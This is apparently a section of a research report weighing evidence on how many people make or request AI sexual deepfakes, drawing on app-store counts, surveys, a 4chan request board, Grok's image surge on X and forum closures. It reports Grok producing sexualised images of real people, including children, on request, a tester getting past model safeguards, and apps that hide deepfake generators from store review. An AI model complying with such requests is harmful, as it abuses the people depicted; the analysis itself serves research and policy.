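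A site can get much of its traffic from direct visits even if most of its users never return. In a hypothetical example, 100 people find a site through a search engine. Eighty never come back, and the other 20 each return five times by typing the address. The site records 100 search visits and 100 direct ones, so half its traffic is direct although four-fifths of its users came only once.

Some direct visits also come from newcomers. A link in a private chat or a phone app often passes on no information about where the visitor came from, so someone who follows a friend's link for the first time can be counted as a direct visitor, just like a regular user. ISD found Telegram channels, bots or affiliate groups connected with most of the 28 sites it examined closely, so many newcomers may arrive this way. Conversely, a returning user who types a site's name into Google counts as a search visitor.

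The breakdown is good evidence that the largest sites have a core of loyal users, but it does not reliably show how many of their users belong to it.

### Billions of downloads

The largest figures for nudify apps are for phone apps. According to ISD, the apps listed in the Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* (January 2026) had been downloaded 705 million times and had earned $117 million. The project's April report found 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue. *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps*, which the project published in October 2026, gave totals of 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion. Between April and October, downloads appear to have grown elevenfold and revenue more than thirtyfold.

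Almost all of that increase probably comes from the way the project searched.

| | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Search terms tried | 7 | 14 |
| Results tested per search | Top 10 | Top 15 |
| Apps counted | About 38 | 135 |
| Total downloads | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Total revenue | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
| Average downloads per app | 13 million | 41 million |

The April searches used terms such as "nudify", "undress" and "face swap". In October, to find out what a 13-year-old could reach, the project set up four test accounts in the name of a boy that age and added general terms such as "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator". By then both stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", so most of the searches that still worked were ones that people might type without wanting to undress anyone.

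In both months, the project counted any app that could undress a woman in a test photo (the women were invented), whatever else the app did. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that the October tally also included apps that could add a bikini or lingerie. This test is sensible for a report on what children can access, but it makes the downloads a poor measure of abuse. A photo editor with 200 million users would add all of them to the total if its filters failed to block one request.

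The lists in the April report mix very different apps. One had a template called "AI remove clothes", with instructions to upload a photo of a real person. Another was a face-swapping app whose developer said it was for fun and creative use, and that he had added safeguards after hearing about the test. There is no way to divide the 5.5 billion downloads between these two kinds of app. The number of downloads for undressing someone would be 55 million if the share were one in a hundred, and 550,000 if it were one in ten thousand.

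The April and October revenues are also worldwide totals for everything the apps sold, and the April figure explicitly covers their whole lifetime. An app may have earned much of its money before it had any AI features. The $3.9 billion is the apps' own revenue, although *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) describes it as revenue that Apple and Google made from nudify apps. The stores take up to 30% of in-app purchases, according to Android Authority's *Google and Apple hosted dozens of AI "nudify" apps despite platform policies*, so their share would be at most about $1.2 billion even if all the money came from such purchases. Most of that share may have had nothing to do with undressing.

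A count limited to face-swapping apps gave much smaller numbers. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores could be used to make deepfake nudes* put downloads of the unsafe apps from Google's store at almost 60 million. The ten highest-earning unsafe apps on Apple's store together made just over $186,000 in a month. These apps also have innocent users, but many of their developers advertised on pornography sites while keeping the app-store descriptions tame.

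### Apps in disguise

Some operators go to great lengths to hide what they sell. In November 2026, researchers found a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as language tutors, workout coaches and editors for pet photos, according to a Wired investigation recounted in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026). After installation, each app contacted a server that determined whether to show the harmless version or a hidden deepfake generator. The researchers could not work out all the rules, but one trigger was installing the app straight after clicking an explicit deepfake advertisement on one of Meta's platforms.

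Apple said that the apps complied with its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers later replaced the approved content with pornography. Both stores have removed many of the apps.

The disguise makes download counts even harder to interpret, because someone who wanted to practise Spanish and someone who wanted to undress a colleague could have installed the same app. It also makes the operators of these apps depend on advertising much more than the big websites do, because a person who searches the app store for an undressing tool has no reason to install an app that looks like a workout coach.

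### Does advertising create demand?

Nudify tools are widely advertised. Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for them on Meta's platforms in 2025, and ISD found that 3,674 accounts on X had posted links to one tool more than 7,000 times in total, often in identical words. The app stores sold advertisements too. In April, an advertisement for an app that could undress women was the first result in three of the Tech Transparency Project's searches of Apple's store.

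An operator earns as much from a customer who used to pay a competitor as from one who had never thought of making a fake nude. Heavy spending on advertising is therefore not by itself evidence that the number of abusers is growing. The effect of the ads on that number depends mainly on whether the people who respond were already looking for a nudify app.

Search engine users are the clearest case of people who were already looking for an undressing tool. Researchers quoted by 404 Media searched Google, Yahoo and Bing for three common terms, and each engine returned a result leading to an undressing tool within the first 20. On Bing it was the first result every time. An advertisement next to such results mostly decides which operator gets the customer. However, when the Tech Transparency Project typed its search terms into the app stores in April, autocomplete sometimes suggested other terms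 that led to more undressing apps.

For the biggest websites, the traffic figures also suggest that advertising mainly directs existing demand. Display advertising and social media together supplied 6.3% of visits to the top ten, and Facebook and Instagram supplied only about 0.5%. Indicator reached a similar conclusion from the advertisements, finding that those on Meta mostly promoted smaller services, with tens of thousands of visits or downloads, while the most popular services relied on referrals from pornography sites and online creators. Visitors who arrive from pornography sites were already looking for sexual material, though not necessarily for fakes of people they know.

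However, advertising and social media could account for a much larger share of new users than their 6.3% of visits, because total visits include repeat visits. If one visit in five were a first visit, and all the visits from advertising and social media were first visits, those sources would account for nearly a third of new users. Nobody outside the companies knows the real proportions.

Some promotion also reaches people who were not looking for these tools. ISD found TikTok videos that suggested uploading a photo of "your crush". The users who posted them said they received free credits for each video. On X, accounts advertised undressing tools in the replies to photos of women in bikinis and, in one case, of a girl who was visibly under age. A man who opens such a photo sees the suggestion, the tool and a possible victim on one screen. Some people who would otherwise have scrolled past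 probably act on this.

The disguised apps fall between these cases. Their operators show the generator to people who have just clicked an explicit advertisement, which selects those who are already interested. But the advertisement may have created that interest a few seconds earlier.

On this evidence, advertising probably creates some new users, mainly through social media feeds and for smaller services, while most traffic to the largest sites comes from people already looking for such a service. Meta could test this better than outsiders could, by comparing people who saw the advertisements with similar people who did not and checking which group was more likely to visit any nudify service in the following weeks. If those who saw the advertisements were more likely to visit the advertised service but no more likely to visit nudify services overall, the advertisements only moved customers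 between operators.

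## The people who make or request the images

Traffic and download figures don't show what people did before they found a tool. Three recent surveys have instead asked more than 25,000 people directly whether they have made or shared sexual fakes. Other researchers have interviewed makers or recorded users' requests on a public message board.

### What adults admit

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) analysed a YouGov survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, conducted in May and June 2023. The survey asked what people had done since the age of 18. Those who mentioned digitally altered sexual images then said whether the material was a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake. In total, 1.8% admitted creating, sharing or threatening to share a deepfake sexual video, and 1.0% admitted creating one. The rates ranged from 0.3% in Belgium to 2.6%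 in the United States. These figures exclude still images, which were the main product of undressing apps at the time.

Only the 28.1% of respondents who already knew something about deepfake pornography were asked a separate question. Their answers imply that 0.6% of the whole sample had made deepfake pornography of ordinary people and 0.5% had paid someone else to make it. These figures are too close to show which was more common. But if paying someone was about as common as making it oneself, lack of skill was probably still an obstacle in 2023 for some people who wanted a deepfake.

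Rebecca Umbach has since led a partly different team in surveying 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the questions this time covered photos as well as videos. One question was whether respondents had "posted, sent, or shown a fake or digitally altered nude/sexual image" of an adult without permission. Overall, 3.2% admitted creating, sharing or threatening to share such images involving AI. The rate was 6.1% in the United Kingdom, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States.

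The difference between 1.8% and 3.2% may not reflect growth, because the two surveys covered different countries, used different companies' panels and counted different kinds of image. Only Australia and the United States were in both. Australia's rate was 2.4% in the first survey and 3.5% in the second, a difference barely larger than chance could produce with samples of this size. The American rate was 2.6% both times, even though the second survey also counted photos.

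The newer survey also allows a rough estimate of how many people who used AI were new to making or sharing sexual fakes. Only 1.4% of respondents reported doing the same things with images altered without AI, although people have been able to make those for decades. If that 1.4% includes everyone with such experience, it could account for at most 44% of the people who used AI, so at least 56% would have had no earlier involvement with older kinds of sexual fakes. However, Hedrih does not say whether the two groups could overlap. If the researchers counted people who had used both methods only in the AI group, the calculation fails.

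People who are new to making fakes may have abused others before. Policing Insight reports that 4.8% of respondents in a ten-country survey of more than 16,000 people admitted sextortion, or threatening to share someone's sexual images to coerce them. This is higher than the overall deepfake rate in either survey. People who already abused others with real images are therefore numerous enough, in principle, to account for all the deepfake abuse that adults admit. The newer survey also fits this explanation, since the most common targets of people who had used AI were current or former sexual partners, who are frequent victims of older forms of image abuse too.

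Their stated motives point more towards newcomers. The most common reasons for creating a fake were to experiment with the technology and to show off, while 22% of creators said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation and 12% said they wanted money. Someone who makes a fake to see what an app can do would not have had that reason before the app existed. But some creators may have said they were experimenting because it is one of the less shameful answers.

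### What young people admit

Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) is one of the few surveys to ask makers how they found their tools. Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the United States in September and October 2024. Twenty-four of them (2%) answered yes to the question "Have you ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of someone else?"

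Of those 24, 71% had learned about the tools through social media, 53% through a search engine and 25% from a link someone sent them (they could give more than one answer). Social media supplied only 3.6% of visits to the ten busiest nudify sites, so it may matter much more for finding a first tool than for returning to a familiar one. But the 71% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points because the sample is so small, and the tools people named included Photoshop and Canva as well as AI apps.

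Their reasons included a dare, curiosity, arousal and revenge on a bully. A teenager acting on a dare is unlikely to collect 20 photos and train a LoRA, so some of these young people probably would not have made the images without an easy tool.

Some respondents who had made deepfake nudes surely said they had not. Thorn recruited those under 18 through their parents or other caregivers, who had to consent, and a 15-year-old may well doubt that the answers will stay private. Among all respondents, 7% said they personally knew someone who, as a minor, had made a deepfake nude of another minor. One boy who makes fakes of his classmates may be known to fifty of them, so this figure does not prove under-reporting. Thorn's 2023 survey of 9- to 17-year-olds gave a higher figure, 11%, but it asked whether respondents believed that friends or classmates had done this, so answers could be based on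 rumour.

False admissions can also distort a survey when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 2% of young people have made a fake and half of them admit it, while 1% of everyone else ticks yes by mistake or as a joke. The survey will report about 2%, which is correct only by luck. About half of the people it counts as makers will never have made a fake, so their answers about tools and motives will be meaningless.

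### Three makers among 28 hobbyists

Interviews give more detail about far fewer people. Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026), in *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, interviewed 28 people who make sexual text, pictures or audio with AI. They recruited participants between April and August 2025, mostly from an online community whose rules forbade sharing NCII. Most of the 28 described making fictional characters or role-playing with chatbots. Three said during the interview that they had made NCII, though none had mentioned it in the screening questionnaire. One of them later retracted the admission.

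One person, who had a background in computing and graphic design, had used an undressing app and had also trained a LoRA of a celebrity because nobody else had made one. This person said they were bored with ordinary pornography and wanted to contribute to the community. Another, a software freelancer, took payment from a client to train a LoRA on a folder of photos of one person, and never asked what the client did with it. A third, who tested AI systems for a security company, got round the safeguards of general-purpose models to make fakes of famous people. The tester claimed to be exposing weak safeguards, but their social-media posts contained little more than the image and the name of the model.

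All three had some technical skill, yet one of them used an undressing app anyway, so the customers of these apps include people who could have made the images without them. Mink and colleagues expect that removing the apps would do less to stop people with these skills than people who rely entirely on the apps. They recruited in a way that favoured active hobbyists, so the interviews are a good source on committed makers but can't reliably show how common such people are.

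Interviewees also described people without AI skills who wanted to make or obtain sexual images. A moderator said that one of the three kinds of newcomer to a large community was people who knew nothing about AI but had heard that it could make pornography. A developer of a tool for making sexual images said that users most often requested a feature to undress the person in an uploaded photo, which the developer refused to build. Another hobbyist had turned down several paid requests for NCII, including one for pictures of the customer's own relative.

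None of the three makers said they had wanted to hurt anyone. Flynn et al. (2025) interviewed ten perpetrators for *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* and found that their motives included curiosity and bonding with peers. Both studies rely on what perpetrators chose to say about themselves, and people who enjoy frightening their victims are probably less willing to volunteer for an interview.

### 16,876 requests in 41 days

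People can ask for fakes anonymously on message boards such as 4chan. From 27 January to 8 March 2026, Cui and colleagues collected 80,366 posts from a 4chan board for sexual requests. The posts included 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos of real people, about a third of them videos. A requester typically posts an ordinary photo of a woman, often with a description of what she should appear to be doing. A provider who has the models, hardware and skill may then reply with the result.

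They used a language model to identify requests and used face-matching software to look for answers in the same thread. The last row below is calculated from their figures.

| | Celebrities | Other people | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 4,261 | 12,615 | 16,876 |
| Answered | 1,074 | 2,740 | 3,814 |
| Share answered | 25.2% | 21.7% | 22.6% |
| Unanswered | 3,187 | 9,875 | 13,062 |

Non-celebrities were the targets of 74.75% of the requests but appeared in only 55.8% of the images and videos, so the material that providers posted unprompted probably leaned towards celebrities. Public collections of fakes and models mostly reflect what suppliers like to make, and may understate how often users want fakes of non-celebrities. The mix of targets also seems to vary by site, since most of the identifiable targets of paid requests on Civitai were actors.

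Cui and colleagues contrast their figure of 55.8% for non-celebrities with 4.7% in earlier research and describe a shift from famous targets to ordinary ones. Part of the contrast comes from the choice of site, since an earlier study they cite looked at a marketplace that allowed only celebrities. The non-celebrities were also not necessarily people the requesters knew. Cui and colleagues counted online influencers as celebrities only if they had more than 10,000 followers, and their classifier was right on 88 of 100 test images. A stranger with 3,000 followers, or a minor actress the software failed to recognise, would therefore count as an ordinary person. At least some targets were acquaintances, however. One provider accepted only people the requesters knew in real life, and others asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester.

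### What the unanswered requests show

The 13,062 unanswered requests are the best available measure of demand held back by the difficulty of getting fakes. In each case, somebody had found the board, chosen a target and asked for a fake, but lacked the skill to make it or a willing provider. They asked in 2026, when undressing apps had already offered images for as little as 6 cents each. Some requesters may not have known about the apps, trusted them or wanted to pay, while others may have wanted a video that a cheap app could not make. An easier tool would presumably turn some of these requests into images.

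People who request these images have already overcome whatever moral reluctance they had and are trying to obtain an abusive image. In terms of the four factors of harm, a better tool would mainly raise their chance of success, which is a capability effect rather than a participation effect. If only people who end up with an image count as abusers, the same change looks like an increase in the number of abusers. Under either definition, the target of a request that now succeeds is an additional victim or suffers additional harm.

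The number of people behind the requests is unknown because about 91% of the board's posts are anonymous. The 13,062 unanswered requests could come from about 13,000 people who each asked once, or from about 1,300 who each asked ten times. Someone who gets no answer has good reason to post the same photo again.

The number of requests is also uncertain. Cui and colleagues' detector classified 95% of 200 sample posts correctly. A 5% error rate across all 80,366 posts would mean about 4,000 mistakes. If these were all ordinary posts mistaken for requests, nearly a quarter of the 16,876 posts counted as requests would not be requests. If the detector missed about as many requests as it wrongly counted, the total would be about right.

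The software also misses answers when a face is unclear, or when a provider sent the image privately or posted it in another thread. Cui and colleagues therefore think the true answer rate is higher. If it were twice as high, about 9,200 requests would still have gone unanswered. A smaller error raises the measured rate, because any fake of the same person in the thread counts as an answer, even if its maker had never seen the request. This error should be most common with celebrities.

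### Who answers, and do they create demand?

Cui and colleagues identified 61 active providers, meaning users who posted under a name and contributed at least five items. Together they made 4,981 items, or 20.66% of the total. The busiest made 780, and the top ten made about 13.5% of everything on the board.

Nearly four-fifths of the items were not posted under the names of these 61 people, although Cui and colleagues conclude that the community depends on them. Those items could be the work of thousands of occasional makers, or of the same 61 people posting anonymously. If occasional makers posted most of them, making fakes is already widespread among the board's users, and banning the 61 would achieve much less than their prominence suggests. Seventeen of the 61 also shared advice on hardware, prompts or training LoRAs, which can help requesters start making fakes themselves.

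Cui and colleagues also argue that visible providers increase the number of requests. Active providers had started all five of the threads with the most requests, and requests peaked when the busiest provider opened new threads. This is plausible, since someone who sees a one-in-five chance of an answer may not bother to post unless a provider is visibly answering requests. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) notes that activity on technical forums similarly jumped after media coverage of tools such as DeepNude.

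But the new threads may only have gathered requests that would have appeared elsewhere or on another day. Suppose the board normally gets 400 requests a day, and gets 700 on the day a popular provider opens a thread. If it then gets 350 a day for the next six days, the week's total is 2,800, the same as usual, and the provider has only changed when people asked. If it instead goes straight back to 400 a day, the total is 3,100, and 300 requests are new to the board, though people might otherwise have made them on another site.

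The provider may also prefer to open threads when the board is busy. The software that identifies requests also considers a thread's opening post, so it is more likely to count a photo with no text as a request if the thread invites people to post photos. A better test would compare the total number of requests, on this board and similar ones, before and after a leading provider disappeared for an unrelated reason.

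Extra requests could also come from existing users. One provider's rules allowed people to request another video once they had received the first, which encourages repeat requests.

### Why counts of victims and images cannot settle it

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed, counts the images and videos it finds. Cui and colleagues cite a Guardian report from March 2026 that the amount of such material made with AI and found online had surged in 2025. A count of this kind is the product of three numbers:

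images found = people × images per person × share found

A surge in images could come from more offenders or from more output by the same ones, and here it could also come from analysts searching in more places. Counts of incidents have a similar weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) charts events involving AI-generated content from a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, but the number of reported events also depends on how much attention the subject gets.

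Victim surveys replace images with targets:

victims who report = people × targets per person × share who know and say so

In Thorn's survey, 6% of young people said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them, three times the share who admitted making one. Perhaps each maker had about three targets, many makers lied, or some were adults outside the survey's age range. If the share of victims rose to 9% next year, there could be 50% more makers, or the same makers could each have targeted 50% more people.

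Thorn acknowledges that many victims never find out about the images. On the 4chan board, fakes of ordinary people rarely left the thread where they first appeared. A victim survey would miss most of that abuse. It would also record an increase if more makers began showing the images to classmates, even if they made no more images than before.

Differences in question wording can also affect survey results more than any real change does. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) describes a 2019 survey of 6,109 people in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, in which 11.3% said that someone had created deepfake or digitally altered sexual images of them without consent. In the ten-country survey four years later, only 1.2% said that someone had created a deepfake sexual video of them. The earlier question covered any digital alteration and the later one only deepfake videos, so the drop surely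 does not mean that sexual fakes became nine times rarer while the tools were improving.

Surveys and public collections may cover different kinds of abuse. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) cites a survey in which men reported deepfake victimisation more often than women. In the newer survey that Hedrih describes, 56% of those who shared fakes had shared images of men and 41% had shared images of women. Yet nearly all the likeness models on the hubs depict women. Men sharing fakes of one another as a joke might explain part of the difference, and so might careless survey answers.

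### A survey that could tell

Most of these surveys ask whether someone has ever made a fake, or has done so since turning 18, so they still count someone who made one in 2018 and then stopped. A more useful survey would ask when each person first made or requested a fake, what method they used, and how many images they had made or requested, and of how many people, in the past 12 months. It would also ask about earlier abuse with real images, to distinguish people who were new to abuse from those who had already committed it without fakes.

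It would then repeat the questions with the same people a year later. In an invented example, 100 makers produce 10 images each in the first year, or 1,000 in total. In the second year, 20 of them have stopped, the other 80 make 15 each, and 60 newcomers make 4 each, for a total of 1,440.

| Source of the change | Images |
|---|---|
| Newcomers | +240 |
| Existing makers doing more | +400 |
| Makers who stopped | −200 |
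| Total change | +440 |

The number of makers has risen by 40%, but existing makers produced more of the extra images than newcomers did. Researchers could have measured the rise in makers with two separate samples, but they could attribute the extra images to each group only by surveying the same people over time.

Such a survey would need about 3,800 respondents in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% in the share of makers. Only about 76 people in the first round would be makers, too few to say much about their habits. Finding 500 makers at that 2% rate would take about 25,000 respondents.

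Researchers can reduce lying with a method called randomised response. Each person rolls a die in private, answers yes on a one and no on a six whatever the truth, and answers honestly on any other number. A yes then incriminates nobody, but if a share *P* of all respondents say yes, the true share is

1.5 × (*P* − 1/6)

The die adds so much noise that, for something 3% of people have done, the survey needs about 12 times as many respondents to be as precise as one that asks directly. The method also hides which respondents are makers, so researchers can't follow them over time. They could still use the method on a separate sample to estimate how many makers deny making images in the main survey.

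Repeated interviews would be especially useful if a popular app closed between rounds, because researchers could ask its former users whether they had stopped making fakes or found another tool.

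## What happens when a tool appears or disappears

The sudden arrival or removal of a tool is the closest thing to an experiment on whether purpose-built tools create abusers. If they do, total abuse should rise when an easy new tool arrives and fall when a popular one closes. If users mainly switch between tools, total abuse should barely change, even when traffic to individual tools changes a lot.

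The difficulty is in observing the total. Suppose, in an invented example, that a forum with 500 posts a week closes, and that posts on the remaining forums rise from 2,000 a week to 2,300. Someone who watches only the closed forum sees a loss of 500, and someone who watches only the others sees a gain of 300. The true change is a loss of 200. But if the other forums were growing anyway and would have reached 2,100 without the closure, then only 200 posts moved, and the closure cut the total by 300 compared with what would otherwise have happened. Researchers estimate the growth that would have happened anyway from a comparison group that the event did not affect:

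effect = change in what the event affected − change in the comparison group

Several things can make this comparison misleading. Image models improve every few months, so sexual fakes would probably have become more common over almost any recent period. Other events can happen in the same week, such as news coverage from which people learn where to find the tools. Users who expect a closure may move elsewhere before it happens. And when abuse moves from a public forum to a private chat, it appears to have stopped.

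### An arrival: Grok on X

In the winter of 2025–26, people used Grok, the closed general-purpose chatbot on the social network X, to undress people in photos on a very large scale. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, describe how little effort this took. Previously, someone making a sexual fake had to find a tool, get a photo of the target, produce the image in private and then post it somewhere. On X, the tool, the photo and the audience were already in the same thread, so a one-line public reply to someone's photo replaced all four steps.

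Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* dates the launch of Grok's image feature to 29 December 2025. Two days later, Elon Musk, whose company owns both Grok and X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days.

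The best-known estimate of how many were sexual comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, which suggests a total of about 3 million sexualised images. These included 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which suggests a total of about 23,000.

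With a sample that large, chance could shift the figure of 3 million by only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is less precise, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The total depends much more on CCDH's definition of sexualised, which covered any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, in a sexual position, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It therefore includes any such pictures that people made of themselves or of invented characters.

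Other counts were lower. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and counted only sexualised images of women. They estimated that these made up 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, and call that figure conservative. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gives the researcher Genevieve Oh's count of about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day in early January. CCDH's total averages about 11,400 an hour over the whole 11 days.

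All these estimates are far larger than earlier public collections. MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. But nudify apps produce most of their images in private, and sites with 40 million visitors a month could plausibly make millions of images in 11 days without anyone noticing. So in principle, Grok's users could have been the same people who were already using nudify apps.

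That probably doesn't explain most of the surge. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts. Users saw a photo, often with other users' requests underneath it, and could immediately add their own. Someone who wants a fake for private use has good reason to avoid asking for it in public, under the target's own post. However, none of these counts shows how many people made the requests in early January, or whether they had used nudify apps before.

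The surge may also have had causes other than low friction. AI Forensics reports that requests to undress people were already growing throughout December, before the new feature was released. Musk's picture then showed people what Grok could do and made it look like a joke, which may have made them less reluctant to use it on others.

### After the restrictions

X limited the chatbot's image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January, and announced on 14 January that the chatbot would no longer show real people in revealing clothing for any user. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half in the last week of December to under 10% by 13–14 January. Verified users made 22% of the images before the first restriction and nearly all of them afterwards.

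These figures point to two separate effects. If verified users had carried on as before and nobody had subscribed to get round the restriction, the paywall would have removed 78% of all Grok's images on X. Among the images that remained, a smaller share showed minimal clothing, which AI Forensics think reflects new safeguards. However, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. According to Holyrood, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January.

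Some of the abuse may have moved to Grok's own app and website, which the restrictions did not cover. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, and that it was much more explicit than the pictures on X. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes a later Wired investigation that found such material still on the service. Nobody has counted how many people switched from X to the app, so total abuse may not have fallen as much as abuse on X.

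Fontana and colleagues measured how much of this misuse remained on X several weeks later. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok, of which 50,041 contained a generated image that they could analyse. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these. A researcher checked the flagged conversations and confirmed that in 1,526 of them (3.05% of the 50,041), a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. In 57 of the 1,526, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Without those, the rate is 2.94%.

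The 65% and 3% figures measure different things, so they don't show that abuse fell. CCDH classified pictures, including ordinary swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues counted explicit requests that succeeded. They have no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether the rate went up or down.

The 1,526 cases in their data came from 839 accounts. Of these, 669 appeared only once, while the other 170 produced 56% of the cases. The nine busiest accounts produced a fifth of all cases, or about 34 each. The users were probably less casual than these figures suggest, because the sample included only some of the conversations. If it caught one conversation in ten, a person who made ten requests would appear once on average. These users are also a poor guide to the much larger crowd of early January, because X had since restricted image generation to subscribers.

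The people who used Grok this way made plain requests and did not need a LoRA, an open model or any trick to get past its safeguards. A policy aimed only at open derivatives would not have applied to any of this. But because Grok is closed, its owner could change the service for every user within days.

### The closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes launched in 2018 as a replacement for the Reddit forum where deepfakes began, a week after Reddit banned that forum. It shut down on 5 May 2025, announcing that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn its service. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier, so the law was almost certain to take effect.

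Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treat the vote and the closure as one event and look for its effects on three other sites. One is 4chan's board for sexual requests. They call the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending visitors there. They counted weekly posts on each site from November 2024 to September 2025, which gave them 23 weeks of data after the vote.

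Their comparison group was ordinary pornography on the same sites, which the two events should not have affected. No single category of it behaved just like the section for fakes, so they used a method called synthetic control, which builds a better match from several categories:

predicted posts = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is the number of posts in one ordinary category that week. The weights *w* cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro chose the weights that best reproduced the number of posts in the section for fakes before 28 April, then used the same weights to predict what would have happened afterwards. The estimated effect is the difference between the real and predicted numbers.

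To check whether chance could produce a gap that large, they repeated the procedure for each ordinary category as if it had been the affected one. They then ranked all the results by how much worse the prediction became after 28 April. If the section for fakes ranks first of 27, the probability of it ranking there by chance is 1 in 27, or 0.037.

| Site and measure | Average weekly gap | Rank | Probability by chance |
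|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes: posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes: newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes": posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities": posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
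| 4chan, requests board: posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

None of the measures fell by a statistically significant amount, and several clearly rose. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the vote and the closure moved the activity to other sites and did not suppress it.

The table leaves out the posts that disappeared with MrDeepFakes, so it doesn't show how total posting changed. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts over seven years, or about 134 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that many posts a week. MrDeepFakes' weekly posting may have been higher near the end, and one post can hold a long video or a few pictures, but a fall in total posting looks unlikely.

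Much of the growth on Website A probably did not come from people moving there from MrDeepFakes. An extra 111 newly active contributors a week for 23 weeks adds up to about 2,550, while MrDeepFakes had only 1,880 contributors in its whole history. The 2,550 may include some people more than once, because "newly active" means only that someone had not posted for two months.

Better tools may have contributed to the increase. In February 2025, Alibaba released Wan 2.1, which could animate a single photo. Posts on Website A began to exceed the prediction in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have been anticipating the American law or reacting to a British compliance deadline on 16 March, and they find a similar gap when they use that date instead. But the release of Wan 2.1 also fits the timing. A better video model would increase posts of AI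 fakes but have little effect on the ordinary categories used for comparison, so the method would wrongly attribute its effect to the vote and the closure. If so, the closure could have kept posting lower than it would otherwise have been, even though posting still rose.

The data from the other two sites have their own problems. An incident took 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote. Only ten sections were ranked, so even first place would happen by chance one time in ten. The 4chan figure also counts replies, not just requests, though 86% of a sample of 1,000 opening posts asked for AI fakes. On Website B, users choose their own tags, so some may have started to label the same pictures "AI-generated" instead of "Celebrities". The American law gave platforms a year to set up a removal process, so the study covers a period before anyone could enforce that duty.

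The study is therefore good evidence that people who post fakes did not stop posting them when a major forum closed. It can't show what happened to people who only watched videos on MrDeepFakes, because they left no posts to count.

### Civitai's ban and the copies

Civitai lost its ability to take card payments on 23 May 2025. That month, under pressure from payment companies, it banned models of identifiable people. The ban meant that it would remove all of the nearly 35,000 models in the Oxford study of the site, according to *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025).

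Users then copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, about one in seven of the models in the Oxford study. They are a smaller share of everything Civitai had to remove, because the study stopped counting at the end of 2024. Users had also saved models elsewhere. Cui and colleagues followed the links that 4chan users shared and found nearly all the sexual models on one archive of files from other hubs. Of the archived models, 63% had been deleted from their original host at least once, and all of those were still available to download.

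The 63% figure is the share of surviving models that someone had deleted, not the share of deleted models that survived. Suppose a hub deletes 10,000 models and the archive saves 630 of them, along with 370 that the hub never deleted. Deleted models would then make up 63% of the archive, even though only 6.3% of them survived. Cui and colleagues started from links that still worked, so their data could not include models that had vanished completely.

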